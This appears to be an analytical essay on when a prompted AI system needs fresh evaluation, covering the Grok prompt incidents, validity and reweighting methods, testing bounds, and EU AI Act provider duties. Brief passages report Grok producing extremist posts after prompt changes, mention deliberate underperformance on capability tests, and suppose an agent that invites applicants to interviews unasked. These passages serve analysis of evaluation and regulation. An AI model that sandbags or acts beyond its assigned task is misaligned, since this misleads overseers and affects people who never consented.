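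System prompts can also discourage refusals. In both of their 2025 experiments, Neumann and colleagues told the models not to refuse, because they needed an answer for every group and every scenario. The models ranked patients for organ transplants. The experiments had no condition without this instruction, so we can't tell how many models would otherwise have declined, but any company with access to a system prompt can add the same instruction.

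### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X when users tag it. On 14 May 2025, it began replying to posts on unrelated subjects, such as baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation early on 14 May, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

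On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Four days later, xAI said that an update to code "upstream" of the bot had brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. It said the update was independent of the underlying language model. Its engineers removed and tested parts of the instructions and traced the behaviour to three lines. These told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply as a human would and keep things engaging.

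According to xAI, the new instruction in May asked for the topic that Grok then kept raising. In July, none of the three lines of instructions mentioned Jews or Hitler, but xAI said the one about tone led Grok to prioritize earlier posts in a thread, including extremist ones, over answering responsibly or refusing. The harm therefore came from the instructions combined with what users had written. A tester who tried the same instructions only on friendly posts might have missed the problem.

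These incidents are good evidence that a small change of text can undo a deployed chatbot's restraint within hours, at a scale no laboratory would attempt. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because outsiders could not rerun the deployed bot with and without the three lines. The company had both trained the model and written the prompt, and it had an interest in blaming something it could delete. Its account also doesn't rule out the model as a contributing cause, since a different model might have refused to praise Hitler under the same instructions.

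### An election test on two interfaces

In a dispute in autumn 2026, testers may have used a model without the instructions that normally accompany it. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published by NPR, reported that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven chatbots. In October, 14% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Claude.

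Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which companies use to send requests from their own software. The nonprofit said it had gotten similar results on the web interface.

In a 2024 test described in the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024), election officials and other experts judged half of the answers from five leading models to be inaccurate. The testers used developer interfaces, which they acknowledged don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots.

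Anthropic had reason to insist on the difference between Claude.ai, its consumer service, and its developer interface. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes safeguards meant to direct people to accurate voting information, and reports that about 0.5% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting in the week studied. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If the safeguards work only on Claude.ai, an error rate from the developer interface is weak evidence of what those people read.

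If the nonprofit is right, however, the added safeguards made little difference to the answers to these questions, and the case is evidence for stability. But "comparable" is too vague to settle this, because the two interfaces could make equally many errors on different questions, just as two CV templates could fail different applicants. A better test would ask both interfaces the same questions on the same days and compare the answers one by one.

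Even a clear difference between the consumer and developer interfaces would not isolate the effect of a prompt, because a consumer service can also add web search, filters and links to official sites. But a company building its own voters' guide on the developer interface may find the disputed test of that interface more useful. Its guide would also start from Claude without whatever Anthropic adds for its own users.

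## When does a prompted use need its own evaluation?

A company building a voters' guide on Claude's developer interface would save some work if the nonprofit's results for that interface also held for the guide. To reuse those results, the company has to infer how the guide will behave from how a similar system behaved in a different setting. That inference depends on several premises, any of which can be false even if the others are true. A prompted use needs its own evaluation when there is no good reason to accept one of these premises and errors could do enough harm to justify a test.

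### Four premises

Let z stand for a kind of input, such as CVs from people who have changed careers. The average harm from a system's errors in a given use is

harm = Σ P(z) × r(z) × c(z),

where P(z) is the share of inputs of kind z, r(z) is how often the system fails on them, c(z) is the harm that one failure does, and the sum runs over all kinds of input. Anyone who relies on an old test for a new use is assuming the following.

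| Premise | Part of the formula | How it could fail for the CV ranker |
|---|---|---|
| The system behaves as before on the same kind of input | r(z) | The new template asks for a bare score instead of a reasoned one |
| The mix of inputs is known | P(z) | Nobody has counted how many applicants changed careers |
| Success means the same thing | What r(z) counts as a failure | The test rewarded matching the advertisement, but the firm wants people who will stay |
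| Errors have similar consequences | c(z) | A wrong answer cost the model a mark in the test and costs an applicant an interview in use |

An adapting party can use arithmetic to correct for a known difference in the mix of inputs, or in the harm per error, if the old test reported results separately for each kind of input. If the standard of success has changed, the adapting party has to score the old answers again. If the system's behaviour has changed, new tests are needed, because the system would no longer give the old answers.

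Educational and psychological testers worked out much of this reasoning long before language models existed. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. The paper defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. It quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Whether a developer's evaluation of a base model is valid therefore depends on the conclusion drawn from it. For example, solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is fair evidence that a model can solve textbook problems in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert.

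Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity. For a claim about the CV ranker, content validity means the test covers the jobs and applicants that matter. Criterion validity means its scores agree with an accepted standard or predict a later outcome, such as performance in the job. Castleman and colleagues used "criterion validity" more narrowly, for picking the better of two CVs. Construct validity means the test measures the quality it is meant to measure, such as merit rather than polished prose. External validity means the result holds in other settings, and consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the scores.

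A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. A tester can directly measure whether a ranker puts the applicant with more of the listed qualifications first. To support the claim that the ranker recognises talent, the tester must also show that the chosen measure captures talent, which is a question of construct validity. A firm can therefore reduce the testing it must do by claiming less. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) observes that construct validity has still received little attention in AI evaluation.

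The framework also contains the strongest argument for not testing a new prompt. Salaudeen and colleagues follow psychometricians who accept a test that reliably predicts a useful outcome, even if nobody agrees on what it measures. If a model's score on a general benchmark reliably predicted how well it ranked CVs under many prompt templates, a firm could rely on the benchmark. But someone would first have to test many templates to show this, and the connection might not hold for a template unlike the ones tested.

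### From 94% to 78%

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers list reasons a result may not generalise but rarely state the conditions under which it does. They set out to supply these conditions, which they call "licenses to transport".

In their first example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the result for each age group from Los Angeles and average these results using New York's age shares:

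P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z).

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group. The asterisk marks New York, and "do" means that the researchers assign the treatment instead of observing who chooses it.

For a prompted model, x can be the template, y a correct answer and z the difficulty of the case. Suppose a model is right on 98% of easy cases and 58% of hard ones. In the test, 90% of the cases are easy, while in the new use only half are. The expected scores are

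test: 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 58% = 94%

use: 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 58% = 78%.

The model's overall error rate rises from 6% to 22% because the mix of cases has changed, even though the model, the prompt and the error rate on each kind of case are the same as before.

The 16-point drop is the change in the share of hard cases, 0.4, times the 40-point gap between the two scores. A better model that scored 99% on easy cases and 97% on hard ones would lose less than a point from the same change. This reason for retesting therefore gets weaker as models improve, at least on tasks where the gap between easy and hard cases shrinks.

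The calculation requires separate scores for easy and hard cases. If the developer publishes only the 94% overall score and the mix of cases, a firm can't tell whether the model will do much worse on its own cases or slightly better. The model might be right on every easy case and 40% of the hard ones, which would give 70% in the new use, or on every hard case and about 93% of the easy ones, which would give 97%.

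### When reweighting fails

Reweighting works only if the model's accuracy on each kind of case stays the same, and a new prompt can change it. Suppose the tested template let the model reason in writing before it gave a score, while the firm's template asks for only the score. The model still gets 98% of easy cases right, but only 40% of hard ones. If the firm's cases are half easy and half hard, the model's overall accuracy is 69%, but reweighting the old results predicts 78%. A template with a helpful worked example might instead raise accuracy on hard cases to 70%, and overall accuracy to 84%, but the firm can't tell from the old results which of these changes to expect.

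The new prompt changes x, the treatment in the formula. The formula can be used to apply the effect of one treatment to a new population, but not to infer the effect of a different treatment. Pearl and Bareinboim represent differences between populations in selection diagrams, where arrows show what influences what and extra nodes point to whatever may work differently in the new population. If the only extra node points to age, researchers can reweight by age. If one points to the outcome itself, the results for each age group may have changed, so reweighting is no longer justified. A reworded template falls under the second case. If extra nodes point to everything, nothing learned in the first population helps with the second, but few prompted systems are that different from what the developer tested.

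Reweighting can also fail when the prompt stays the same, because the categories mean something different in the new setting. In Pearl and Bareinboim's second example, the researchers in Los Angeles did not record age and instead grouped people by language skill, which is correlated with age but has no effect on the treatment. New Yorkers may be much younger than Angelenos with the same language skill, so they may respond differently.

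A firm could make this mistake by sorting its test cases by CV length. Suppose the model did badly on long CVs because most of them came from people with complicated careers. If a university then uses the same ranker for lecturers, whose CVs are long because they list publications, the poor score on long CVs may not apply to them. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that the same data can fit both kinds of causal explanation, so better statistics from the old test wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, and someone has to find out why the model did badly on the long CVs.

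*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that this approach leaves too much out. It describes a "portability trap", in which people move a tool from one social context to another without understanding how the move may make it misleading or harmful. Technical methods for adapting a tool to a new setting treat a change of context as a change in the statistics of inputs and correct answers. But settings also differ in what people consider fair, and a tool can transfer badly even between two court districts.

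The consequences of errors also differ between uses, so the same false positive and false negative rates can be tolerable in one setting but not in another. A CV screener that wrongly passes somebody gives the employer a little extra work, whereas one that wrongly rejects somebody may end that person's application. In a criminal court, wrongly flagging a defendant as dangerous can keep that person in jail.

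The four premises address only part of this objection, by including the standard of success and the harm per error. Somebody still has to decide how much harm a wrongful rejection does, and an employer and a rejected applicant are unlikely to choose the same number.

### How much do clean tests show?

Suppose a firm runs its finished template on n cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So the firm can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

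If a prompted use goes through 60 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 5%, at 95% confidence. The bound falls to 1% after 300 such tests and 0.1% after 3,000. A firm that has seen no failures in 300 tests and expects 10,000 applicants can't rule out nearly 100 failures. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests.

The rule assumes independent cases drawn from the same mix as the real use. If 90% of the 300 cases were easy, only 30 were hard, and 30 passes out of 30 give an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate for hard cases. The rule also assumes that nobody reworded the template after seeing the results. People often violate this assumption by fixing the template whenever a test fails and then reporting that the last version passed every case.

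### What carries over from the base model?

Upper limits on dangerous capabilities carry over best to new prompts. When a developer concludes that a model can't give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, that conclusion covers every prompt, including the CV template. An error rate doesn't carry over in the same way, because it describes only the prompts that the tester used.

The claim about every prompt is the weak point, because testers can try only some prompts. How far the limit can be trusted depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the best possible performance out of the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to measuring "the full extent of model capabilities". If a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI plans either to work around this or to assume a conservative upper bound. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*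 treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because later techniques and better surrounding software may get more out of the same weights. This policy is sensible, and it means that a limit carries over only if the developer has left a safety margin.

The limit also depends on tools. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "with the right tools and access". If an adapting party gives a model better tools than the developer tried, the developer's limit no longer applies. A finding that Astra has this ability also doesn't show whether a job applicant could use it by putting instructions in a CV, so somebody would have to test the ranker to find out.

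A system prompt can strengthen or weaken a model's general tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests, so these carry over to a prompted use less well than the model's limits do. Error rates, fairness and fitness for a task carry over least well.

Fairness is especially fragile because it can change when nothing about the system does. Suppose a ranker misjudges 2% of CVs without a career gap and 20% of CVs with one, regardless of who wrote them. At one firm, 30% of the women who apply have a gap and 10% of the men do. The ranker misjudges 7.4% of the women and 3.8% of the men. At another firm, where 10% of each group has a gap, it misjudges 3.8% of both. A test with matched CVs that differ only in the applicant's name would find no bias at either firm. (The figures are invented.)

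Selbst and colleagues are right that a guarantee about a tool may not hold once people use it. In their example, a judge follows a risk score only some of the time, so the actual decisions no longer have the error rates that the tool's makers promised. Recruiters who override the ranker for some applicants and not others would have the same effect. Selbst and colleagues also claim that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment, and never of the tools inside them. That seems too strong, since it is meaningful and useful to know that a ranker scores identical CVs differently when the names change.

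Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide evaluation into three layers, which test what the system can do, how people interact with it, and how it affects society more widely. A capability test can show that a chatbot often states falsehoods, but whether anyone believes them depends on who uses it, for what, and how clearly the application labels its output. Weidinger and colleagues therefore call capability tests "critical, but insufficient". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly says that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing the model beforehand.

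Talking about results for "the base model" is slightly misleading. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) argues that prompting a model is always an intervention rather than a neutral observation. Even without the thesis's larger philosophical claims, one can accept that every published score belongs to a model together with the prompts in the test. A firm that writes a template is therefore moving from one prompted system to another, and a developer can help by publishing the prompts it used.

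### What makes developers test again?

Developers test a model with their own prompts, including benchmark questions, attempts to provoke harmful answers, prompts meant to bring out the model's full ability, and the system prompts of their products. They cannot test a customer's template before the customer writes it.

The companies' safety policies mostly tie further testing to new models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, commits the company to a risk report covering all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. It also requires a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days of finding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A customer's new prompt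 template doesn't trigger any of these reports or analyses. This omission is easier to defend because the policy covers only catastrophic risks, and findings about the limits of a model's dangerous capabilities carry over best to new uses.

OpenAI also assesses risk model by model. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it assigned risk levels to the three models in that family and adapted its safeguards to each. But new evidence can also lead OpenAI to reassess a model. It first thought Astra might reach its highest level of concern for cyberattacks, then ran more evaluations and concluded that Astra did.

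OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest to a use-based trigger for a new evaluation. When the company decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. A party adapting a model could do the same on a single page. These rules may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the *Preparedness Framework*.

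The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations demonstrate a system's performance under conditions similar to those of its deployment, and document how far the results generalise. For a prompted system, the model's original developer usually can't do this, because only the party adapting the model knows those conditions.

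Evaluation can also continue after a system goes into use, with people checking less as evidence builds up. Suppose a clinic lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

By the 3/n rule, 100 prescriptions without a fault would put an upper bound of 3% on the fault rate, and 500 would put it at 0.6%. These cases also come from actual use, so nobody needs to argue that test patients resemble real ones. The scheme would suit many prompted systems, including the CV ranker, but the reviewer must be able to see the errors, and the errors must be tolerable once review happens only afterwards. A wrong acne cream usually meets both conditions better than a wrong dose of a heart drug.

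### Same prompt, new model

A firm can keep its template unchanged and still end up with an untested system, because the vendor may replace the model. The failure rates r(z) depend on the prompt and the weights together, so a change to either can alter them. The firm might also switch models itself to save money. If it moved its template from GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of that family, to the cheaper Luna, it would be running the same instructions on a different model with different safeguards.

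The new model will often be better on average, which can hide new mistakes. If the score rises from 96 to 98 correct pairs out of 100, the new model may have corrected all four old errors and failed on two pairs that the old model got right. The five-doctor panel helped weaker models most, so a team that upgrades its model may also be keeping elaborate instructions that no longer help much.

When a developer releases a new model, it repeats hundreds of pages of general tests, but those tests don't include the prompt templates that customers already run. Customers who kept their test cases can repeat their own evaluation quickly, perhaps in an afternoon. Those who never had any, like most of the teams that Pan and colleagues studied, must rely on users to notice that something has changed. A firm that can choose when to change models should run the old and new models on the same cases before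 it switches.

### Testing without testing every prompt

Nobody can evaluate every prompt separately. Salaudeen and colleagues call it intractable to create a tailored evaluation for each claim. If a rule required a separate evaluation for every custom version of ChatGPT, people would either stop making custom versions or ignore the rule.

The four premises suggest how to avoid this. An organisation can put prompts in one class if they do the same task on similar inputs, their outputs are judged by the same standard, and errors would have similar consequences. It can then test the class with several wordings instead of testing each prompt. Anthropic already does something similar with models. It expects to analyse similar ones together as long as it can justify the grouping.

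A firm could abuse such classes to avoid testing its CV ranker, for example by filing it under "document analysis" with the prompts that summarise meeting notes. One safeguard is to test a few randomly chosen prompts from each class individually. If their results differ by more than the organisation can tolerate, it has to split the class.

The tester should also record which jobs, languages, document formats and model version the evaluation covered, and treat anything else as untested. Software can enforce some of these limits, for example by sending a CV in an untested language to a person. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a compact form for this record by describing every measurement as the amount of some concept in a population of instances. For the ranker, that might be the share of wrongly ordered pairs among CVs submitted in English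 for nursing jobs at this hospital. If any part of that description no longer fits the use, the firm knows what to check.

The amount of testing should depend on how many people the system affects, how badly an error could hurt them and whether anyone can correct it. A template that corrects commas needs almost no testing, because the employee who uses it sees every result. An employer that screens 10,000 applicants and wants 95% confidence that gross failures will affect fewer than 20 of them needs 1,500 test cases without a gross failure. An employer with 200 applicants a year would do better to have someone read the CVs than to run that many tests.

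Some cases also take more work to test than others. Castleman and colleagues' method can generate thousands of clear-cut pairs automatically, so a firm has little excuse for not running those. Realistic borderline cases need judgments from experienced recruiters, who may disagree. A firm could run the automated tests after every change and the recruiter-judged tests once or twice a year, much as OpenAI combines frequent automated tests with periodic deeper ones.

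This leaves some risk in the classes that get little testing. Errors in CV summaries, for example, matter as much as errors in candidate rankings if recruiters stop opening the original CVs, even though summarising seems harmless. Organisations therefore need to consider how people rely on the output as well as what the prompt says.

### How much testing does the CV ranker need?

A recruiter who asks the firm's assistant to rank six CVs needs to read them but doesn't need a formal evaluation, because reading six CVs takes less time than testing anything. If 40 recruiters each make such a request every week, the firm has about 2,000 untested rankings a year and should treat them as a class of use. It could test typical requests, or give everyone one tested template and tell them to use it.

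For the firm's own template, the developer's limits on dangerous capabilities still apply, so the HR department has no reason to repeat tests on pathogens, but it does need evidence about ranking. A reasonable minimum would be a few hundred clear-cut pairs for each family of jobs, matched CVs that differ only in signs of race or gender, and a set of past applications that nobody used while writing the template. The department could then introduce the ranker in stages. At first, recruiters would judge every CV before seeing its score. Later they would check a sample, which must include applicants near the bottom of the list, because otherwise nobody would look at the people the ranker wrongly rejected. The ranker would need retesting after a new model version, a substantial rewrite or a new kind of job, in addition to any assessment the law requires.

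A vendor can spread the cost of testing over all its customers, so it has less excuse for a limited evaluation, and its mistakes reach more people. It should report results separately by type of job and type of CV, because customers who receive only an average can't adjust it to their own applicants. It should also repeat the tests before it changes the model. Customers would then have to check only what the vendor can't know, such as their own mix of applicants, what they count as a good hire, and any criteria they have added to the template. With such a breakdown, the retailer that extended its tool from shop jobs to accountancy could have checked beforehand whether the vendor had tested it on applicants for accountancy jobs.

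## When does regulation treat a prompted system as new?

Lawmakers have to specify in advance which changes create legal duties, whereas an evaluator can decide case by case whether a changed prompt needs new tests. Laws differ on which changes count. Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, the main trigger is a change in a system's intended purpose, so a firm can take on a developer's duties by prompting an existing system to rank CVs. The EU has a separate test for models, based on the computation used in training, so a new prompt cannot meet it.

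### What counts as high-risk?

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of regulated products. Others have a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. The list includes recruitment, and specifically filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a system and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer, which uses a system under its own authority, has fewer. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Before release, the provider must also carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Providers of recruitment tools can do this themselves. The provider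 then registers the system in an EU database and keeps the documentation for ten years.

Whether Annex III covers a system depends on the system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as shown in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documents. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how the European Commission interprets this definition.

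Under the draft, a vendor can't avoid the high-risk label by having a recruiter approve every decision. One of the draft's examples is a tool that compares CVs with a job description and produces a list such as "top 5 candidates". Recruiters can override the list, but the European Commission still classes the tool as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to their decisions.

The Act exempts some systems on the list, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for an assessment that people make. But it does not exempt systems that profile people. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects, such as likely performance at work, from people's data, so a CV ranker does not qualify for the exemption.

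### Three ways to become a provider

Three events can make somebody the provider of a high-risk system, even if they didn't develop it. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the rule as it has stood since July 2026, when amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect.

| Event | Was the system already high-risk? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Putting one's own name or trademark on it | Yes | A staffing agency sells a vendor's CV ranker under its own brand |
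| Making a substantial modification | Yes, and it remains so | A retailer adds video analysis to the ranking tool it bought |
| Changing the intended purpose | No, but the change makes it so | A company turns a general chat assistant into a CV ranker |

The last event matters most for prompting. CERRE concludes that a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general chat system becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It adds that the legal trigger is the new purpose, not any technical change. If the company used the same model and almost the same template to rank suppliers' brochures, it would have no high-risk duties.

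The Act also covers systems that somebody puts into service for their own use, so an HR department's template can make the firm a provider even if nobody outside the firm uses it.

It is harder to say whether Article 25 applies when one recruiter pastes in six CVs and asks for a ranking. The article doesn't require the prompt to be stored or used a minimum number of times. The law firm DLA Piper reads the rule broadly. Its *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) says that the user of a multi-purpose system determines its intended purpose, and may take on a provider's duties if that purpose is high-risk.

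This reading fits awkwardly with Article 3(12), which ties a system's purpose to the provider's documents, because the recruiter has written none. The Act also has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for some uses outside the intended purpose, so the recruiter arguably misused the assistant without giving it a new purpose. A firm could argue the same about its stored template, but less convincingly, because a template that sets out how every recruiter should rank applicants looks a lot like instructions for use. Houkes and Vermaas's distinction between using a thing and communicating a plan for its use would suit the Act's wording quite well, though no court has adopted it.

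### Edits to a ranker that is already high-risk

A different test applies to changes made after a ranker is on the market as a high-risk system. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The Act treats a substantially modified system as new and requires a new conformity assessment. CERRE notes that, under the EU's general guide to product rules, the manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

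In CERRE's clearest example, a retailer buys a tool for ranking outside applicants. Its HR department then uses the tool to choose employees for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that judges candidates from video recordings. Annex III lists promotion as a separate use, and both the new data and the video feature could create new risks. If the original assessment covered none of this, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider.

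Other changes are harder to classify. The HR department might use the vendor's settings to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The vendor might replace the base model with a newer version that changes the tool's accuracy. Whether these changes are substantial depends partly on what the vendor planned for, so the same model upgrade could be routine for one vendor and require a new assessment from another. That seems reasonable if the plan specifies which tests the new model must pass, but merely stating that the model may change should not be enough to satisfy the rule.

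The wording of the original assessment matters a great deal when a retailer extends its tool from shop jobs to every vacancy. CERRE treats this case as ambiguous because the tool still ranks outside applicants. But the vendor had assessed it for entry-level retail roles, and ranking accountants is outside that purpose. If the vendor had instead written "ranking job applicants", the retailer could argue that the purpose had stayed the same, even though the evidence about accountants would still be missing.

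Changes to a prompt can also count. CERRE's list of changes that may alter a system's risks includes revised system prompts "that unlock new capabilities". In a prompt template for ranking CVs, correcting a spelling mistake shouldn't affect compliance, but deleting the instruction to give reasons might, because recruiters would find it harder to check the rankings.

A series of small edits is harder to handle. CERRE suggests that regulators could require a periodic review of whether minor updates have added up to a substantial modification. If someone edits the template slightly every day for a year, the reviewer would compare the current ranker with the one the provider last assessed, without having to identify which edit created a new ranker.

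### Staff who only summarise CVs

The rules are hardest to apply when people use a general assistant without intending to build a new system. For example, when HR staff rank candidates themselves and use the assistant only to summarise or compare CVs, CERRE finds it unclear whether that use is close enough to recruitment to make their company a provider.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, converting file formats or sorting degrees into standard categories can count as preparation, and software that displays an unaltered employment history may fall outside the rules. Assessing how well a candidate's experience fits the job description is high-risk if it appreciably influences the hiring decision, even if it doesn't determine the outcome.

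A summary falls between these, since what it omits can affect the ranking. If the recruiter asks for "the experience most relevant to this post", the assistant also has to judge what the post requires. By the draft's reasoning, that request is closer to an evaluation than a plain request for a summary is, and a request to compare several candidates is closer still. The wording of one employee's prompt could therefore affect whether the employer has a provider's duties.

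The exemption for preparatory tasks is of limited help because it depends on the provider assessing its own system and documenting the result, and here the company thinks of itself as a customer. The company may have read the Commission's answer that an employer who gives its staff licences for a model does not become the model's provider. That answer is correct, but it concerns the duties attached to models, not whether the employer has turned the assistant into a high-risk system.

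DLA Piper adds that tools sold as mere support can drive outcomes in practice, especially when firms use them at scale or early in selection. A firm that wants to rely on the exemption should therefore check that its recruiters still open the original CVs.

CERRE finds the same problem at a university where teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and model answers, then grade the students' work by hand. Evaluating learning outcomes is a high-risk use. Teachers never give the assistant the students' answers, but a mistake in its model answer could lower the grade of everyone who got the question right.

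### Agents that start recruiting unasked

An agent can carry out a high-risk task that nobody gave it. Suppose a manager asks an agent with access to her email to fill next week's calendar with the most useful meetings. Her inbox contains 60 job applications, and the agent invites four applicants to interviews. It has in effect selected candidates, although neither the manager nor the agent's developer intended it for recruitment.

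CERRE concludes that Article 25 is poorly suited to such cases because the rule assumes that somebody has deliberately given the system a new purpose. The European Commission says its rules for AI systems already cover agents, but calls its thinking about agents preliminary.

Under the draft guidelines, a firm can't avoid the high-risk label by having one agent summarise CVs, another score them and a third send invitations, because regulators would assess the agents together. This applies only if the agents jointly serve an *intended* high-risk purpose, so it doesn't cover the manager's calendar.

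One way to fill the gap would be to look at what an organisation gives an agent access to. An employer that gives an agent access to job applications can foresee that it will act on them, even if it can't foresee how. The employer could block the agent from contacting applicants, or accept that it has a recruitment system and test it as one. This would still be a judgement about how the system is used, but it would apply even if no one had written "rank the candidates" in a prompt.

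### Assistants sold for every purpose

The discussion so far has assumed that the general assistant starts out as a system that is not high-risk, but the draft guidelines make this less certain. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially if the system can feasibly perform them and the provider could reasonably foresee that people would ask it to. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them.

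DLA Piper describes this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. Many providers may find that presumption hard to rebut because they advertise their assistants for human resources or legal research.

The presumption could change who is responsible for testing a prompted CV ranker. The change-of-purpose rule in Article 25 applies only to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk". If the assistant was high-risk from the start, a firm that prompts it to rank CVs hasn't made it high-risk. The firm would arguably be an ordinary deployer, and the assistant's provider should have assessed it for recruitment before release. If the provider has clearly excluded recruitment, the firm becomes the provider of a new high-risk system by writing the same prompt. (A vendor that sells the ranker under its own name would be a provider either way.)

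There is a case for making a firm's duties depend on another company's advertising, odd as that is, because a company that promotes its assistant to recruiters has invited them to rely on it and knows far more about the model than they do. In practice, though, providers can't test prompts that customers haven't written yet, so most will probably exclude high-risk uses as clearly as they can. The draft also isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

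### What the original provider still owes

When a firm becomes the new provider of a system under Article 25, the original provider no longer counts as that system's provider, but it must help the new one. The European Commission's text of July 2026 sets out this duty in more detail than before. The original provider must give the new one enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing.

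A firm with a CV template could use a list of known failures to decide which kinds of CV to test first, and documentation of the developer's tests to see which results it doesn't need to reproduce.

The original provider can opt out, however, by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. If a developer excludes recruitment from its assistant's permitted uses, the assistant is more likely to stay out of the high-risk category, and the developer no longer has to help a firm that builds a ranker anyway. That firm then has all the duties of a provider but less of the information it needs to fulfil them.

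Some duties may still apply despite the opt-out. Developers of general-purpose models must, with some exceptions for open-source models, tell companies that build systems on them about the models' capabilities and limitations. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model used in it to agree in writing on the information and assistance the provider needs. CERRE noted in June that this paragraph had no opt-out, which left it unclear how the two rules fit together, and the July text did not add one.

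CERRE also finds that the firm has no direct duty to tell the original provider it has changed the system. A provider with many customers may be unable to monitor how they all use its system, and it can't warn a firm about a weakness in ranking CVs if it doesn't know the firm is using the system for that.

### Why no prompt makes a new model

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from systems, and the test for a new model is technical. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission took the view that someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

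For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

Prompting uses no training computation, so it can never reach the threshold, however much it changes the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning rarely reaches it either, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications of any kind currently do, describing the criterion as mainly forward-looking. Technical tests can in principle encourage companies to choose prompting over fine-tuning, but this threshold is so high that it will rarely affect that choice.

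The Commission also counts all versions a developer derives from the same large initial training run as one model, even if they are sold under new names. A vendor that moves its CV ranker to another of these versions is therefore still legally using the same model. The move may still be a substantial modification to the ranker, because the new version can fail on different CVs.

This combination makes some sense because most duties attached to models, such as documenting the training process and data, concern matters that a customer's prompt doesn't affect. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess systemic risks, which they are much better placed to do than an HR department.

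### When do these rules apply?

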